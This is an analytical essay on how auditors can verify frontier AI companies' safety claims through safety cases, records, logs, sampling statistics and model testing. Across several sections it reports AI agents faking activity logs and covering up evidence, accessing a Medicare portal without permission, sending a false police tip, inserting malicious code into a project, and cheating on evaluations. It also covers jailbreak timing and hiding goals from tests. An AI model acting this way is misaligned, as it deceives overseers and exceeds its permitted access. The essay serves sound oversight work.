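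Developers and governments now use safety cases, or arguments much like them. UK AISI has published sketches of cases for more advanced models. It also suggests that when someone posts a jailbreak online, a company's incident team could consult an existing case to see whether the argument already allows for it. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the company's models posed a very low risk of sabotage and describes the exercise as practice for future obligations. Anthropic published an internal review and one by METR alongside it. In February 2026 the company rewrote its framework to rely on such arguments instead of fixed safety levels, and it now plans to publish a risk report every three to six months.

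An outside reviewer can accept a company's conclusion and still reject its evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. One question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50 percent. An employee who thought the probability was 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

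Five employees first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR had no reason to think that these conversations strongly pressured anyone, but it saw only summaries of them. METR agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because no credible report of such automation had appeared after months of public use. If METR had signed only the conclusion, readers would not have learned that the company's own evidence failed to support it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not.

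Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance in other industries, think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model, whereas engineers in established fields start the case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. A case written only to justify release can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues also criticise one AI safety case that lists test evidence directly under a claim, with no argument for why the evidence supports it.

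Auditors can act on both complaints. They can ask for dated versions of the safety case, because a version written after a launch can't have informed it. They can also ask what result would have made the company delay. If nobody at the company can name one, the safety case probably wasn't a real test.

### Designed well, but did it run?

Auditors test a control's design and its operation separately. To test the design, they check whether the control would prevent the harm if it ran as intended. To test the operation, they check whether it ran that way throughout the audit period and on everything it was supposed to cover.

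Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons could have passed the design test and failed the operation test. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers screened none of the conversations on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the exchanges never reached a reviewer.

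Anthropic later had one of its models search the conversations, and staff read the transcripts that looked most worrying. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", and it wrote that the discovery made other unknown gaps of this kind more likely. Its February report had not considered the contractor platforms, which a safety case would treat as a missed route.

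Someone attacking the public product at any time in those eleven months would have found the classifiers working. An auditor could have discovered the gap by comparing the number of exchanges the company's models took part in with the number the classifiers screened. That comparison works even when a control's own log is switched off, provided the total number of exchanges comes from a separate system, such as the one that measures computing use.

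One could also call this a design failure, since a careful designer would not let a single setting turn off both a filter and the record that the filter was off. That is a good reason to test the design of the company's whole system and not only the classifier.

### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a safeguard fails on a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n attempts in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An auditor who sees n clean results can set this equal to 5 percent and solve for p:

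p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a safeguard doesn't fail in any of 59 trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is just under 5 percent. If the true rate were 5 percent or more, 59 trials without a failure would happen less than one time in 20.

| Clean trials | Failure rate they support | Bypasses that rate would allow in 10 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Under 5% | 500,000 |
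| About 3,000 | Under 0.1% | 10,000 |
| About 3 million | Under one in a million | 10 |

A company could truthfully report that its filter stopped all 3,000 attacks in a test, even if the filter would miss nearly 10,000 in 10 million attempts. The danger depends on what gets through. Ten thousand scattered fragments of textbook biology might help nobody, but 200 good answers given to one determined person might be enough to cause harm.

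Stricter claims quickly require much more testing. If each attempt takes a tester 10 minutes, 3,000 attempts take 500 hours, but 3 million would take 250 people a year. A single bypass in 3,000 attempts also raises the upper bound to about 0.16 percent, and the auditor would then need about 4,700 attempts in total, with no second bypass, to support "under 0.1 percent" again.

Software can easily generate millions of test prompts, but they are rarely independent. If 3,000 prompts are really 30 ideas, each worded 100 ways, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the auditor has only 30 independent trials. The upper bound is then 9.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

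Real attackers violate the assumption even more, because they choose their attempts. Imagine a filter that blocks everything except requests written in one disguise, which appears in one of every 100,000 test prompts. A random test of 3,000 prompts has a 97 percent chance of missing it. An attacker who discovers the disguise will use it for every request, succeed every time and perhaps post it online. The low average failure rate on test prompts therefore doesn't predict how often the attacker will succeed.

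That is why Clymer and colleagues measure how long skilled people take to get past the safeguards, and have them keep looking for ways past them after release. Their risk model still treats each misuse attempt as independent. They acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. Those values would have to be very cautious to account for a jailbreak that spreads to many attackers at once, because those attackers' attempts would not be independent.

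The formula is much more dependable for checking whether a control operated. Suppose a company promised that staff would review every serious alert, and it had 20,000 of them last year. If the auditor picks 59 at random and finds that staff reviewed all 59, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that staff missed fewer than 5 percent of the 20,000. This holds even if all the missed alerts came in one week, because the auditor sampled at random from a fixed set of past alerts.

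Small samples can still miss short failures. If a classifier was off for 11 days in a year and an auditor checks 25 days at random, the auditor has a 45 percent chance of missing all 11. An automatic check of all 365 days would be better and probably cheaper. Sampling also provides no information about records missing from the list being sampled. An auditor who sampled only public traffic at Anthropic could have checked a million exchanges without finding one from a contractor.

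### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this:

| Level | Time | Main access | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with the safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks |
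| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, all relevant staff and decisions, continuous monitoring | The company has no hidden training run above an agreed size |
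| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | The company complied, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust and can't detect a gap between its documents and its practice. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-1 audit would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's contractor gap. An AAL-2 audit would have found it only if someone had thought to include the contractor platforms. An AAL-3 auditor, with a full view of the company's deployments, would have had a much better chance of finding it.

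The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The most advanced developers might include, for example, any company that in the past year had a system within three months of the state of the art. Very roughly, an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best, though they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

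There is little practical experience with the levels. The paper classifies a few recent assessments as AAL-1, but acknowledges that auditors in some other fields would not call work at that level an audit. AVERI planned to run pilot audits when it started, according to *The Launch of AVERI* by its founder, Miles Brundage. METR's review of the Anthropic report was closest to AAL-1, since it took about seven weeks and relied heavily on what the company chose to share.

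The names of the levels are also easy to misread, because they describe how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. A company that advertised a "high assurance audit" without disclosing the findings would tell the public almost nothing about its safety.

### What an auditor could honestly sign

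The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, has one auditor report whether a developer "substantially complied" with its framework, and another assess whether its measures ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". An honest compliance report on a company with a contractor gap might include this:

> The company promised to screen all traffic for help with biological weapons. It screened all public product traffic on each of the 60 days we selected at random. It did not screen contractor traffic from January to April. We consider this a material deviation.

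Every sentence but the last states a fact that another auditor could check. The auditor must still judge whether the company "substantially" complied, a term the bill does not define. A pass is easier to justify if contractors account for a tiny share of all traffic, but harder if they are also the easiest way in for someone planning an attack. If the company had promised to screen only the products it sells, the auditor might have to report full compliance.

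An honest adequacy report would contain many more conditions:

> In our judgement, the safeguards made it impractical for novices to get useful help from the public assistant. This judgement assumes that the company fixes new jailbreaks within a month. We could not test the company's estimate of how many people will attempt an attack, and we have no reliable estimate of the risk that a foreign government steals the model.

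Judging whether the risk is "acceptable" is much harder. If the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success are each uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction, their product, the expected damage, could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The auditor must then compare it with the model's expected benefits, which are also uncertain. Even full access to the company would leave most of this uncertainty, because it concerns future events outside the company.

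The lead assessor's signature on an adequacy report would certify only that the report is accurate and complete, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts, and that it followed the rules. The assessor would separately sign an opinion on whether the company's planned corrections are adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. The bill lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments, and the Under Secretary could make both documents more useful by requiring each IVO to list the routes to harm it considered, the pass mark for each, and its level of assurance.

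Showing that a safeguard fails is much easier than showing that it works. If one tester gets the model to give most of the dangerous answers in an afternoon, the auditor can repeat the method and reject the company's claim without knowing how many attackers exist. Under the bill, the developer could still argue that the model's benefits outweigh its risks even with the safeguard broken.

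## What records, logs and interviews can prove

An auditor can check many safety claims without testing a model. Records can show who was able to copy a model's weights, when somebody turned off a filter, and who approved a release over an objection. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. One of its examples is whether the company's monitors cover every deployment.

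The main weakness of this evidence is that the company produces nearly all of it. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily a complete one. An auditor therefore needs a second source for each important fact, preferably from outside the company, because a dishonest company can forge documents that agree with one another, as the German payments company Wirecard did.

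### Seven kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can prove | How it could mislead | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model files | Who could open or copy the weights | The inventory leaves out an old copy | The storage provider's list of files; network records of large transfers |
| Access logs | Which account opened what, and when | Several people share an account, or someone edits the log | Door badges; records from staff laptops |
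| Training and internal use | When training ran, and who used the model | Staff file a run under another project | Computing bills; the chips' own usage records |
| Release decisions | Who approved a release, and on what evidence | Someone writes down the reasons afterwards | Timestamps on messages and test results |
| Incident register | What the company noticed and how it responded | Staff missed an incident or called it a bug | Victims' logs; the auditor's own search |
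| Safety team's staffing and authority | Its size, budget and formal powers | The team has a veto that it never dares to use | Payroll; a list of launches the team delayed |
| Confidential interviews | What people knew and how they made decisions | Fear, loyalty or poor memory | Documents; former employees |

A check on model files should start with a list of every copy, because a perfect log for one server doesn't help if an engineer left the weights on another. The auditor can then look for large transfers out of the company. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the company's alarm goes off when someone sends out more than 50 gigabytes in a day. A thief who takes 10 gigabytes a day will have all the weights in 100 days without setting off the alarm, and an auditor who reads only the list of alarms would find nothing wrong.

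Access logs have become less reliable now that AI agents can alter them. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as their most sensitive security systems. METR had already found that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs in the Hugging Face incident. An auditor should ask which accounts, including those used by agents, can change each log, and give more weight to records stored on systems the agents can't reach.

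Timestamps are often the best evidence about a release decision. If managers approved a launch at 10 a.m. and the results of the biological weapons tests arrived at 4 p.m., the managers can't have relied on those results, even if the minutes record that they did.

Payroll records can show that a company employs 80 safety researchers, but not that their advice influences decisions. An auditor could ask for a list of every launch that the safety team wanted to delay in the past two years, and what happened next. An empty list is hard to interpret, because the launches may all have been safe or the staff may have learned that objecting was pointless.

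Interviews can help explain a list like that. The auditor should choose whom to interview, keep managers out of the room and put the same questions to several people separately. But what employees say in these interviews may be hard to use in public. When Apollo Research began an assessment at OpenAI in November, it agreed not to publish information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's statement in Mowshowitz. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

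That rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means an engineer's account of an ignored warning may never appear in a report. Interviews are therefore most useful for finding other evidence. For example, if an engineer remembers the date of an argument about a launch, the auditor can request the messages from that day.

### A worked example: Anthropic's 14-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed limits on how quickly companies use new models to build better ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make future models more capable. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an AI Futures Project forecast that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two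 weeks.

Before checking whether Anthropic kept its 14-day commitment, an auditor would have to settle what the commitment means. According to the wording reproduced in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), for 14 days "after training" a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not apply the model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Each of the quoted phrases has more than one reasonable reading.

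*When does training end?* Developers train a model in stages. Suppose the main training ends on 1 March and the last round of adjustments ends on 22 March. A 14-day wait counted from 1 March ends on 15 March, a week before the model is finished. Counted from 22 March, it ends on 5 April, three weeks later. The wording also doesn't clearly cover checkpoints, the versions that a company saves during training, so researchers might use a nearly finished model for weeks before the wait begins.

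A new model could be Anthropic's best without advancing the industry's frontier, if a competitor already has a better one. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the wait as covering the company's "most advanced AI models", which would include such a model. It is also unclear whether a cheaper model that matches the old one's test scores advances the frontier.

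The auditor needs to know what counts as capabilities research. A safety researcher might use the new model on day 6 to fix a bug in code that the capabilities teams also use. The fix wouldn't be "aimed at" improving future models, but it might still speed up their development. The auditor also needs to know whether the capabilities teams may use a dataset that the safety team made with the model during the wait.

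Anthropic should answer these questions in writing before the next model finishes training. Otherwise it could choose whichever reading fits the logs. The auditor could then ask for these records:

| Record | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of training runs and checkpoints | The end date matches the chips' usage records | Staff used a nearly identical checkpoint weeks earlier |
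| History of access permissions | Capabilities teams had no access until the wait ended | Someone on those teams gained access on day 6 |
| Usage logs | Every request came from permitted work | Requests came from a capabilities project |
| Computing records | Total use matches the logged requests | The chips did work that no log explains |
| History of changes to training code | The model wrote none of the changes | The model wrote a change on day 9 |
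| Exceptions and messages | Managers approved no exceptions | A manager allowed one "urgent" use |
| Interviews | Researchers describe having to wait | A researcher describes a way around the block |

If the usage logs list 2 million requests during the 14 days but the computing records imply about 2.3 million, the 300,000 unlogged requests could be harmless speed tests. They could also come from a project with its logging turned off, like the contractor platforms that Anthropic overlooked until April. The auditor would trace the requests to particular machines and accounts before drawing any conclusion.

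One confirmed change to the training code on day 9 would refute the claim, even if the other records were clean. If all seven were clean, the auditor could report finding no use of the model for capabilities research on the company's systems, under the agreed definitions. The auditor still couldn't rule out that a researcher had copied an idea from a colleague's screen, but a few such cases would hardly matter.

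Amodei also wants a law giving evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can assess a company's risk controls and "verify that they operate as described" (quoted by Lifland). Checking his company's promise would be a good first test for these evaluators, because most of the evidence they need should be in ordinary business records.

### Measuring how long a company takes to notice

An incident register is more useful if it records when each event happened, when the company detected it and when the company told anyone affected. The time from event to detection measures how quickly the company's monitoring catches incidents, and the time from detection to report measures how quickly its managers respond.

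In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching the cost of Australian healthcare got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) assembles the dates from press reports and OpenAI's own account:

| Date | What happened | Days since the event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent got into the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI found the activity | About 58 |
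| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency told Australia's signals intelligence service | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asked OpenAI for details | 96 |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to detect the breach and almost four more to report it. A rule requiring a report within 24 hours of detection would have removed nearly all of the second delay but would not have shortened the first. OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing earlier training and evaluation records after the Hugging Face incident. Its live monitoring had apparently missed the breach, and without the other incident it might never have looked. A register should therefore also state how the company found each incident.

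Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used government emails and texts to examine the agency's own delays. OpenAI had sent its warning to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The company later acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI's records alone can't establish what the agent did. The company reported that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, while Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) reported in September that investigators were still examining that allegation. The server's logs would be the best evidence, provided they go back to June. Both sides reported no evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal medical records.

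In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, Fortune reported in October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The length of the delay isn't enough to identify the fault. Anthropic needs more reviewers if a monitor flagged the tip in July and nobody read the alert, or a better monitor if nothing flagged it. Police records would have been little help in finding the problem because the tip was marked as spam.

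Average detection delays can also mislead, because a register contains only the incidents that someone found. A company that starts searching its old logs will add incidents with very long delays, so its average will rise even though its oversight has improved.

An auditor can estimate how many incidents are missing by searching a sample of the logs independently. If the company's register has n₁ incidents from the sampled period, the auditor finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, then the total number N is roughly

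N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a company's incident register has 40 incidents and an auditor, searching separately, finds 30, of which 20 are already in the register. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, so the company missed about a third. This method, which biologists also use to count fish in a lake, assumes that the two searches are independent. But incidents that are easy for the company to spot are usually easy for the auditor too, so the true total is probably higher than 60.

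### What METR learned from reviewing Anthropic's reports

METR has published several reviews of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also interviewed key employees and had the company complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected to rely on, but it could not publish the answers.

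METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could be doing some "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. The review also changed the report. An earlier version listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic fixed problems between versions. A reader who saw only the final version might think the first draft was better than it was.

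All the non-public evidence in that review came from Anthropic's own documents or its staff's answers. For example, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it. A "no" from a company would show only that the people replying knew of no complaint. A confidential channel from employees to the reviewer would be a much better check.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, shows how much follow-up questions can add. METR read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked more than two dozen questions. It learned from the answers that an automated scan of training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4 percent of them. Anthropic had done a basic human review of those tasks, which reassured METR considerably.

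METR also learned of methodological problems with Anthropic's test of whether the model could secretly carry out a suspicious side task during ordinary work. The model was probably worse at this than the report stated, which was good news. But the error made METR think other experiments in the report were more likely to contain undetected mistakes.

METR concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested. METR later reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research and found that a staff survey was weak evidence. That review led Anthropic to plan changes to its report, and METR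 (2026) updated its review to cover them.

Nobody is required to commission such a review. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested a review of the August 2026 risk report but had not. The risk report covered events only up to 15 July.

### Showing secrets to an outsider

Companies have some good reasons for not publishing all this evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it could help attackers and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Attackers can also target reviewers. Earlier in 2026, one of METR's access keys was stolen, though it worked only for public models.

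Several methods let an auditor examine secret material without taking it away:

| Method | How it works | Status at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| On-site reading | The auditor works in the company's offices on its devices | In use at Anthropic; agreed for pilots at OpenAI |
| Limits on copying | The company restricts notes, downloads and removal of papers | The FRONTIER Act would allow them for compliance audits |
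| Redaction | The auditor sees everything and the public sees an edited version | Used in METR's reviews |
| Secure computing environment | The auditor searches sensitive data but can export only approved results | Company devices offer part of this; stricter versions are mostly proposals |
| AI summaries | A model reads the secret material and answers the auditor's questions | Proposed |
| Cryptographic proof | A digital fingerprint reveals any later change to a file or log | Proposed as audit evidence |
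| Hardware proof | A chip certifies which software it ran | Proposed as audit evidence |

Anthropic has given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

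OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets them out for a six-week project due to start in early December. Transluce will see selected alignment tests, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training. It can ask for more, but OpenAI can refuse. It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though internal models caused the Hugging Face incident. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone with authority over the company could act on them. Transluce will also publish a list of what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

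Working on site doesn't guarantee auditors much access. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had limited Apollo's four-month assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outside researchers told EconoTimes that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). A written list of systems and dates, agreed before the work began, would have made the dispute easier to settle.

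Readers have more reason to trust a redacted document when an outside reviewer has read the missing text. METR checked how much Anthropic cut and why, whether the cuts balanced secrecy against transparency, and whether they hid anything important to METR's own disagreements. In the Opus 4.6 review, it found all five cuts reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Readers still can't check the cuts themselves, so they have to rely on METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's.

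Cryptographic proof would reduce the need for trust in a different way. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character of the file produces a different fingerprint. To protect a log, the company can include the previous fingerprint in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the fingerprint after entry n. Suppose the company gives the auditor its latest fingerprint on 1 March, and someone later deletes an entry from 9 February. When the auditor recalculates the chain in April, the result won't match the March fingerprint. The auditor doesn't need to read the log in March, so the company can hand over the fingerprint without revealing any secrets.

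This proves only that nobody changed the log after 1 March. The entries could have been false when the company wrote them, or events could be missing. During the months when Anthropic's filters and logging were off for contractors, 133 million exchanges went unlogged, but a chain of fingerprints would still have shown the log as intact.

Hardware proof could help with missing log entries. Some chips can sign a statement identifying the software they are running, so a company could show that a machine had its logging program switched on. The auditor would still need a reliable count of the company's machines, because an uncounted machine could run a model without logging. Brundage and colleagues reserve such proofs for their highest assurance level and want companies and governments to fund trials.

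## What tests on the models can prove

Complete records could show that a filter ran on every conversation for a year, but somebody has to test the model to learn whether a skilled attacker would get past the filter and how much harm the model could then help to do.

Testers measure a model's dangerous capabilities, the strength of its safeguards and its conduct. OpenAI intended its July 2026 hacking test to measure capability, but the break-in at Hugging Face revealed more about the models' conduct.

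| What the test measures | Access the tester needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the model could do for someone determined to cause harm | A version without safeguards, and a large computing budget | A refusal looks like inability |
| Safeguards: how hard it is to get dangerous help from the product | The public interface, with the same protections that customers get | The tester measures a product that nobody uses |
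| Conduct: what the model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm | Its written reasoning, its internal workings and realistic tasks | An honest mistake looks the same as deception |

Written reasoning is the text that many models produce while they work through a problem. The internal workings are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Researchers can partly interpret these numbers. A tester with "black-box" access sees only a model's inputs and outputs.

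### What a model could do

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy is the simulated network of a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had left a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but this one had no planted route, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, reports Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Three OpenAI models attacked the network without human help and with their cyber safeguards off:

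| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an error in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The test is still strong evidence that the models can take over a well-defended network once they are inside, but it doesn't establish that they could have broken in from outside. The ability to take over from inside is dangerous on its own, since real attackers can get a foothold by tricking one employee. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

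The network had automated security controls, but no staff were watching for intruders during the test, either, so the results don't show whether the models could have avoided detection. The network was also smaller than most company networks, which gave the models less to navigate but fewer ways in.

Successes in a capability test prove more than failures do. Twelve successes in 12 runs support a success rate above 78 percent on this network, with 95 percent confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because, as the institute acknowledges, the model might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions. In other work, UK AISI showed that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes its measured capability and how fast the field appears to be advancing. An auditor with a small budget will tend to underestimate the danger. *Audits Need Access, Data,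 and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) proposes varying an auditor's access, data and computing together to see how much each improves the result.

The choice of test can also affect an auditor's conclusions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. The same model solved Zero Energy, a simulated network, in every completed run. Both results can be right, because finding new flaws in real products is a different task from taking over a simulated network. An auditor who had seen only the Elite score might have greatly underestimated the risk.

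Whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon is harder to test, because a person has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. All the participants worked alone in a laboratory on separate tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

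Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The trial was too small to establish that the models were no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent, and with so few successes, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

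Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range may be the most useful number for an auditor. If a company's risk estimate assumed that its mid-2025 models tripled a novice's chances at each task, this trial would be evidence that the estimate was too high. The trial can't support a similar claim about the models of late 2026. It also measured average novices, who often struggled to get accurate answers from the models, and the researchers warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

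### How long safeguards hold

Experts test safeguards by trying to get past them and timing how long it takes. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems, compares two models released six months apart. UK AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. They spent about six hours finding one for hacking requests in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the spring of 2026.

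An improvement from 10 minutes to seven hours is large, but the protection is still modest if the jailbreak keeps working. A novice who needs 200 answers could use the same jailbreak for all of them, so the seven hours would average about two minutes per answer. That is far less than the half day per answer that the hypothetical company in the earlier example had to demonstrate.

This comparison somewhat understates the safeguards' effectiveness. Most novices would take longer than a government expert, and a company may notice their attempts and ban the account. If the company exempts the tester's account from bans, as it might to keep the work moving, the test measures only the filters, not enforcement. A better test would also use some ordinary accounts that the company's security staff don't know belong to the tester.

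Expert hours may also become a less reliable measure of how hard a system is to break. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can replace skilled labour with computing power, testers will have to report the cost of an attack in dollars as well as hours.

Companies often publish a refusal rate. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI chose the requests, and the rate doesn't account for attackers who try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer. The rate also leaves out OpenAI's account monitoring, which would cut off some attackers soon after they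 succeeded. An outside tester needs to attack all the safeguards together and then find out which of them stopped each attempt.

The institute tested GPT-5.5's capabilities and safeguards separately, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. An auditor needs both results because a jailbreak matters little if the model has no dangerous capabilities. If the model can take over a hardened network, the company is relying almost entirely on its safeguards.

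### What a model does unasked

Testers sometimes discover bad conduct while measuring something else. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The tests ran with internet access on and misuse filters off. UK AISI then built a test for this kind of conduct and found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

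A model's conduct during a test can also make its capability score unreliable. UK AISI observed cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer on the test machine gets the same score as one that did the hacking, so a tester should read the transcripts of a model's successes before accepting them.

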